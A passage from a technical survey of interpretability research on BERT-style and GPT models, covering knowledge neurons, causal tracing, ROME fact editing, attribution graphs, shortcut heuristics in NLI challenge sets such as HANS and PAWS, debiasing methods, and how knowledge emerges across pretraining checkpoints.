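where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal value and $P(w)$ the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value $w$. In practice they added up the gradient over 20 steps from zero to $\bar w$. For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.6 normally and 0.5 without the neuron, the score is 0.1.

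A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of the prompt instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

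Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Some of the drop is expected, because the neurons were chosen using a score that measures the effect of switching them off. Dai and colleagues found better evidence in new sentences they collected from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a sentence mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked), and 0.019 when it mentioned the subject alone.

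They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they edited random neurons. To erase a relation, they set the values of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing places of birth doubled perplexity on that relation and raised it by only 1.1% on others. For citizenship, perplexity rose only from 28.0 to 38.3, so BERT probably kept much of that information.

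Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the plural "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included them. It had the same effect on "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun but doesn't have to. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, including simple co-occurrence, which don't amount to knowledge.

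Feed-forward layers could store both grammar and facts, so the number neurons alone don't refute the idea that these layers store facts. A stronger objection is that if a handful of neurons held a fact, changing them should change the model's answer more reliably than it does. Suppressing the number neurons reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of minimal pairs, and an earlier evaluation of fact edits in two other models found success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%.

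*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that the method finds neurons that direct the flow of information instead of storing it. Many of the same neurons scored highly on nearly all of 20 factual prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the right answer's probability by 8 points on average. The test was looser than the original, which compared different wordings of each fact and kept only about four neurons. Still, it shows that a high attribution score is not enough to identify a stored fact.

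### Causal tracing of one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched whole layers instead of single neurons. Their main model, GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters), completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They studied this fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restored one clean hidden state at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

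Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Hidden states near the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

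Meng and colleagues then restored early hidden states while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. The early states lost most of their effect, which did not happen when the researchers held the attention outputs instead. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in the subject and add its properties to the hidden state, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

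### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If a middle layer stores the Space Needle's location, changing that layer's weights should be enough to change the model's answer to Paris. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) does this by changing only the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer. In ROME, a key is the layer's whole pattern of neuron activations rather than a single neuron, and $W$ maps each key to a value.

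The key $k_*$ for the Space Needle is the average activation pattern at the name's last token, after 50 short random texts. To find the new value $v_*$, ROME searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" without much changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

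where $C$ describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The update is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the dot product of $C^{-1}k_*$ and $k$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ were (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) would keep its old value, while one with the key (0.5, 0.9) would get half of the change. An edit can therefore spill over to similar subjects.

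Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the intended object a higher probability than the alternative. The intended object is the new one for the edited subject and the old one, which is still correct, for similar subjects.

| | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
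| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME did well on all three measures, while fine-tuning damaged the model's answers about similar subjects and the knowledge-neuron edit hardly worked. ROME's edits also carried over to longer text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", and it did not change the field of the physicist Robert Millikan to medicine. But the scores are lenient, because the new object only has to be more likely than the old one and need not be the model's top prediction.

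ROME changes one fact at a time, while its successor MEMIT inserts many at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists PMET and AlphaEdit as later methods and notes that all four make assumptions about how models store facts in their weights. But the edit needs only a linear map. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited matrix held the original fact.

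### Where to trace and where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer.

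Success was measured as the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. It had a slight negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and a correlation near zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

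Those figures overstate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failed edits at that layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for other editing methods, whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues also changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noisy input, as tracing does. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

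They suggest that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where the hidden states carry information about a fact, whereas an edit only has to override that information somewhere before the output. Tracing did correctly identify the subject's last token as the best position for an edit, but it can't identify which layer to change for a particular fact or show that a successful edit replaced the stored original.

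### Edits that do not spread

Editing one fact in a model often fails to update other facts that follow from it. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College in Dublin to Harvard, for example, the model's answer about which city they studied in should change too. Yao and colleagues found in 2023 that edits carried over to simple paraphrases about 90% of the time, but to implied facts like this one only about 50% of the time.

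Niu and colleagues gave further examples from GPT-2 XL. After ROME changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit that changed the model's predicted verb from "are" to "is" after "the authors near the taxi drivers" did not change the verb it predicted after "the pilots near the dancers".

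The Ottawa example reveals less about editing than it seems to, because unedited causal models often can't reverse a fact either (the reversal curse), and Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The failure with "tooth pain" is more serious, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. ROME ties the new value to the activation pattern of one name, so an expression that produces a different pattern may retrieve the old answer. This shows that the edit is narrow, but the original association could still be broader.

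### How attention extracts the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed information through the whole computation, again in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In "Beats Music is owned by", the answer is "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many properties of Beats Music to the hidden state of its last token.
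2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's hidden state.

Evidence for the first step comes from applying the output layer to the subject's hidden state. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. The share measures related words, not facts. For example, the list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta".

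To study the other two steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the relation or the subject. Blocking the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation had its effect in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last token first. In 68.2% of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

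Attention does more than copy the answer from the subject's hidden state, where the answer ranked about 1,000th among words on average just before extraction. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so feed-forward layers are not the only place where these models store facts. The account also helps explain why ROME works. If an early edit adds "Paris" to the hidden state for "Space Needle", later heads can extract it as usual.

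### Re-tests on newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models matched earlier findings, with large effects in early feed-forward layers. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. But holding those attention outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect, which doesn't fit the claim that they are essential. Choe and colleagues thought this test was too weak, so they zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time instead, and the results again pointed to attention. Zeroing can cause general damage to a model, so the difference between model families is plausible but not firmly established.

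Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process the subject of a prompt. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they might pass Merkel's embedding through only layers 4 and 8 and give the other layers up to layer 8 the hidden states for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" and not "English", those two layers are enough to process the name.

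Across 2,000 facts per model, the subject needed no further processing after layer 5 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. For most facts, no single layer was enough. The necessary layers had gaps between them in 79% of cases in Qwen but only 33% in Llama. In about 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the answer.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that Hase and colleagues got their result because an edit can succeed at any layer the computation has to pass through, even if the fact is not stored there. The redundancy also makes it unlikely that one layer holds a whole fact, but they don't know whether the models use the deeper route in normal operation. They also tested whole layers, so their results don't separate feed-forward storage from attention.

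Theoretical work still treats feed-forward layers as efficient stores of facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews evidence that the number of facts a trained model stores grows with its parameter count at the best rate theory allows. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) builds fact-storing layers and finds a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how easily the rest of a transformer can use them.

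Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a one-layer transformer in which each subject's embedding contains its attributes and the feed-forward layer only selects the one that matches the relation. When they gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the unchanged feed-forward layer worked on a new set of facts, so it could not have been storing the old ones. Training can therefore produce a model that stores facts in its embeddings, but large models are unlikely to rely mainly on this method. A tokenizer splits a name like "Pietro Mennea" into several pieces that other names share, so the name has no embedding of its own. In GPT-2 XL, only 4.1% of the top words from a subject's average embedding were related to the subject.

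### Attribution graphs of facts

Single neurons may be the wrong unit for studying how models store facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes recall in terms of features, which are directions in the hidden state that represent something recognisable. In its example, a feed-forward layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the athlete, and weights link that feature to facts about him. Models represent many more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features.

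Researchers separate the features by training transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer but use only a few features at a time from a large learned set. For a single prompt, an attribution graph then shows which features contributed to other features and to the answer. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes two March 2025 papers in which Anthropic introduced these graphs and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

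The best-known case is a two-step question: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas, and replacing that representation with one of California changed the answer to "Sacramento". *MicroLens* (2026) reproduced the swap in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Texas" was readable at the token "Dallas" from layer 7, well before the logit lens could detect it. At the end of the prompt, "Texas" appeared at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26.

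This extends the three-step account. The first lookup happens at the subject, and the second happens after attention has moved the result to the end of the prompt. This may also explain why edits fail to spread. ROME would change the capital of Texas in an early or middle layer at the word "Texas", but the Dallas question doesn't contain that word, and the model retrieves the capital much later. *ACE* (2025) calls these later lookups implicit recall steps and develops a method for editing them.

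The intermediate step also appears in graphs for similar questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) built graphs for 100 such questions, half about US states and half about countries. An automated system found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the graphs, and people found them in two of the other three. But the presence of these features in a graph doesn't prove that the answer depends on them. In *ADAG*'s (2026) graph of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, many groups of features concerned other states and their capitals and hardly affected the answer.

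## Challenge sets and shortcut heuristics

BERT answered some factual questions by guessing from a name, and its high scores on other tasks sometimes came from shortcuts too. Researchers studied these shortcuts most closely in natural language inference (NLI), where a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

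### Answering without the premise

The standard NLI datasets were SNLI, based on image captions, and MNLI, which covers more genres. For both, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

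It succeeded because the crowd workers wrote differently for each label. They often contradicted a premise with words like "nobody" and "never". "Cat" also suggested a contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the original photos showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses contained general words such as "animal", and neutral ones often added a reason or an adjective like "sad". Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which used the example about the dogs.

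Gururangan and colleagues then called a test example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not. DIIN, a strong model from before BERT, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that models relied heavily on these clues, which they called annotation artifacts. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition, so DIIN must also be using the premise to score 72.7% on them.

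In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of these, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that used both sentences scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label. These results show that some datasets contain shortcuts, but not that models given both sentences use them.

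### Three heuristics in HANS

To find out which shortcuts models use, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS. It targets three rules of thumb, or heuristics, for deciding that a premise entails a hypothesis. From 30 templates they generated 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which the heuristics get right. The table gives the accuracy of BERT-base after fine-tuning on MNLI:

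| Heuristic: a premise entails | Pair on which it fails | Heuristic right (%) | Heuristic wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken sequence of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| any complete phrase in its parse tree (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

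The same model scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, so HANS has only two labels and guessing would score 50%. BERT's scores in the last column are far below 50%, which points to a systematic error. People found HANS sentences harder than MNLI's, but crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), and linguists averaged 97% overall. So difficulty alone doesn't explain why BERT's errors were so one-sided.

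BERT failed every time the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as when "The doctor saw the lawyer" became "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet it does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires it to distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data more than the model. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with another shortcut. Fine-tuning on such data does little to make BERT use what it represents about sentence structure.

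### Argument comprehension without the cue words

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT-large's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for untrained people.

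Niven and Kao measured how useful a single word $k$ could be as a cue. If $\alpha_k$ is the number of examples in which exactly one of the two assumptions contains $k$, and $c_k$ is the number of those in which that assumption is the right one, then

$$\text{productivity}=\frac{c_k}{\alpha_k},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples. For "not", productivity was 61% and coverage 64%. Choosing the assumption with "not" and guessing in the remaining cases would thus score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. One word can't explain a score of 77%, but BERT could combine many cues. When Niven and Kao trained it on the assumptions alone, without any claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%.

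Niven and Kao then added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the right answer switched. Each pair of assumptions now appeared twice with opposite answers, so a model that used only the assumptions would score exactly 50%. BERT-large's average accuracy fell to 50% and its best run to 53%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This is a fair description of the models they trained, but those models had only 1,210 training examples, in which cues helped predict the answer. The experiment doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task from better data.

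### Other ways to control for shortcuts

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) controls for word overlap in paraphrase detection. It contains both true paraphrases and pairs with similar overlap but different meanings, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which share all their words. After fine-tuning on Quora questions, BERT scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from them. Only 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that calls every pair a paraphrase.

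Contrast sets control for artifacts that a test set shares with its training data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. For example, changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. Most of the original wording remains, so a model that relies on incidental cues will tend to give the same answer to both versions. Across ten datasets, performance fell by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues point out that although a low score reveals a problem, a high score can't rule one out, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

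*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests one ability at a time. Some of its tests are simple sentences with known answers. Others make an edit that should leave the model's answer unchanged, such as replacing a place name, or should shift it in a known direction. BERT-base scored 92.7% on a standard sentiment test but misjudged 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa misjudged 7.2%. BERT's 94.6% failure rate on neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft" is less informative, because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

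### Rare counterexamples

Larger models did better on HANS from the start. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) found that BERT-large outscored BERT-base by 42.4 points on one group of sentences with relative clauses, though both scored below 10% on some subsequence templates. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, investigated where such improvements come from. They fine-tuned models for up to 20 passes through the data, whereas three or four are usually enough. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the second row shows earlier results for comparison:

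| | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base, earlier studies | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base, longer fine-tuning | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large, longer fine-tuning | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, longer fine-tuning | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The heuristics give the right answer on half of the HANS examples, and the overall scores include that half. If RoBERTa-large got all of those examples right, its overall score of 77.1% would mean it got about 54% of the other half right.

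Tu and colleagues traced the gains to rare counterexamples in the training data. They counted 727 non-entailments in MNLI whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, more than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues counted but still only about 0.2% of the data. When they removed the non-entailments with the most overlap, accuracy on HANS fell, and with 6.4% of the data removed, most models' accuracy was close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. Models also learned the counterexamples slowly. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

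This also helps explain why scores improved unevenly. Of the 727 counterexamples, 85% involve lexical overlap, and with longer fine-tuning BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS but only 52.7% on subsequences. The Quora data has 247 counterexamples of the kind in PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but reaching 90% on PAWS was difficult even with nearly 12,000 examples. Pretraining therefore helps a model learn from a few counterexamples, but the model still needs some.

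### A hundred runs of the same model

Since the standard test contains few counterexamples, it can't distinguish a model that has learned from them from one that has not. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS examples where the right answer is non-entailment, the range was much wider:

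| | Lowest (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object exchanged | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive read as active | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All subsequence examples | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| All constituent examples | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The 0% on exchanged subjects and objects in the original HANS study was thus partly bad luck. The study's general conclusion holds, because no run did well on subsequences or constituents. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support from Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that did well on lexical overlap and those that did badly lie in separate low-loss regions of weight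 space.

Comparing two models on a challenge set therefore requires several fine-tuning runs of each. Choosing the run with the best standard score doesn't help, because those scores hardly differ between runs.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add the missing counterexamples to the training data. In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100% with no loss on MNLI. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs raised BERT's score on the Quora part of PAWS from 33% to 85% without lowering its score on ordinary Quora pairs. A model that ignores word order did not learn from the same pairs, so PAWS tests sensitivity to word order.

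These gains carried over only partly to new sentence types. McCoy and colleagues left some of the HANS templates out of training and tested BERT on them. BERT was right on every example that swapped subject and object, but it rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained invalid inferences from passives, and BERT had probably learned to reject all inferences from passives. On a separate test of comparisons between people or animals, the added examples raised accuracy on short non-entailments from 28 to 73%, but on long ones only from 26 to 33%.

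Tu and colleagues trained models on several related datasets at once instead of writing counterexamples. BERT-base improved from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and lost 0.8 points on MNLI. RoBERTa-base did not improve on HANS, though it gained 9.1 points on PAWS.

Debiased training instead changes how much a model learns from each example. In a common version, called product of experts, a separate model learns only the shortcut. The main model then trains on the combined prediction

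$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{shortcut}}(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the sentence pair and $y$ the label. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the shortcut model gives the right label 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9 and the loss is only 0.11. If it gives the right label 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. Researchers discard the shortcut model after training.

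This method requires knowing the shortcut in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically and uses them to debias BERT-base. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS, and from 9.5% to 54.3% on its non-entailed lexical overlap examples, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. The result on the lexical overlap examples was unstable, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three runs. Using single words associated with a label raised accuracy on these examples only to about 40%, because single words can't describe a relation between the two sentences.

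Debiasing doesn't always lower the standard score. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), accuracy on SNLI was 0.2 points higher with debiasing, although a difference this small could be chance. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) instead trains the network to represent the hypothesis in a way that a classifier can't use to predict the label. Both methods may discard useful information along with the artifact. When Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the easy examples, they noted that "animal" does follow from "dog" and that a model should learn this.

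### The heuristic core

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested whether shortcuts have their own attention heads, which researchers could then remove. They used a BERT that had trained on MNLI for long enough to do well on some of the HANS non-entailments, and searched for subnetworks that reproduced the full model's predictions, using 12 random seeds. Subnetworks with about half of the attention heads removed stayed within about 3 points of the full model's MNLI accuracy, but differed greatly on HANS. One scored 41.4% on exchanged subjects and objects and 18.0% on clauses after "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% of the heads removed, the subnetworks still scored 74 to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS.

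Bhaskar and colleagues propose that the model learns to generalise by adding attention heads that build on the output of nine others, which they call the heuristic core. These nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it did well on HANS, and were present before the model began to improve on HANS. Four of them link words that occur in both sentences. This is evidence against the explanation that the model contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and for grammar, which compete during training. The smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on HANS also grew as accuracy on HANS rose, whereas a switch to a separate, more compact solution should have made it shrink.

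The table shows what happened when they replaced heads' outputs with their averages, in per cent correct:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object exchanged | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 |
| Three core heads | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 |

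Removing the shortcut's attention heads made the model rely on the shortcut more, so removing them isn't a remedy. The result also suggests that "heuristic" is a misleading name for some of these heads. A model has to establish which words match to compare two sentences correctly, and its error is to check nothing else. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warned that models with 7 billion or more parameters may learn to generalise differently.

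### Shortcuts in larger models

The early HANS scores come from models fine-tuned on MNLI. Current models usually answer such questions from a prompt, without that training, so we can infer little about them from the early scores. HANS has been public since 2019 and its templates are easy to learn, so a high score today would be weak evidence of general ability.

Large models can acquire other shortcuts in pretraining. In 2023 Nick McKenna and colleagues found that LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM models tended to accept a hypothesis if their training text supported it, regardless of the premise. BERT's overlap heuristic, by contrast, used the words in the premise but ignored their order. The larger models also favoured entailment when the hypothesis used a more common expression than the premise. They did significantly worse on examples where these tendencies led to the wrong answer.

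Word overlap still mattered in some later studies. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models usually did better on inferences involving metaphors when the premise and hypothesis had similar wording. This is a correlation, and paraphrased pairs may be harder for other reasons. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also leave a model reliant on word overlap. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI, and its new training method improved their HANS scores mainly on non-entailments.

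Replacing sentences with explicit descriptions of their meaning may not stop models from relying on shortcuts. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trained models on graphs that specify who did what to whom. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their symbols. The paper suggests that the models learned to match these symbols instead of comparing roles.

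Language models now also write training data, which can contain artifacts too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three models write hypotheses in place of crowd workers. Classifiers could again predict the labels without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on the other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, so the models probably share some writing patterns. Combining data from several models may therefore not remove the artifacts.

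## How grammatical structure arises in training

By examining their model at several points during fine-tuning, Bhaskar and colleagues found that the heuristic core came first. Researchers can study pretraining in the same way. They save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, while it trains, and later run the same probe or test on each copy.

### The order of learning

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million training steps. They tested every checkpoint on grammar, facts, common sense and reasoning, and recorded how far into training the model came within 3% of its best score on each test. Scores on linear probes for grammar reached that level after 20% of training, scores on BLiMP after 36%, and scores on most tests of facts and common sense after more than half.

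Many of the reasoning tests showed no lasting improvement. The model never did better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects. On questions such as whether a chicken "never" or "always" has horns, its best score came before training began.

The threshold depends on the model's own best score, so the model can reach it early just because a test is easy, as part-of-speech probes are. BLiMP is better evidence because it doesn't use a trained probe. On BLiMP, the model learned subject-verb agreement early and some other constructions later.

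The order stayed the same when Liu and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, news or stories alone. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text barely helped, even on facts, whereas a larger mixture of all three sources improved every kind of knowledge. In 2020 Cheng-Han Chiang and colleagues found that factual knowledge in ALBERT, another BERT variant, did not generally improve during pretraining. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the narrow set of facts that Chiang's study tested. Their own model also levelled off quickly on those facts.

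### How much depends on the random seed

Checkpoints from one run can't show whether another run would develop the same way. Many BERTology papers have a similar weakness, since they examined only the weights Google released. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, therefore pretrained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data. They published all 25 models, along with 28 intermediate checkpoints from each of five runs.

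On most standard tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new models. Differences between seeds were larger on challenge sets. After the models were fine-tuned on MNLI, their accuracy on the HANS examples where the heuristics fail varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. McCoy and colleagues had started all hundred of their runs from the same pretrained weights, so they could not detect this variation.

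Results on a test of gender bias varied even more. The test measures how closely a coreference system's preference for "he" or "she" with each of 60 occupations follows the share of men and women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

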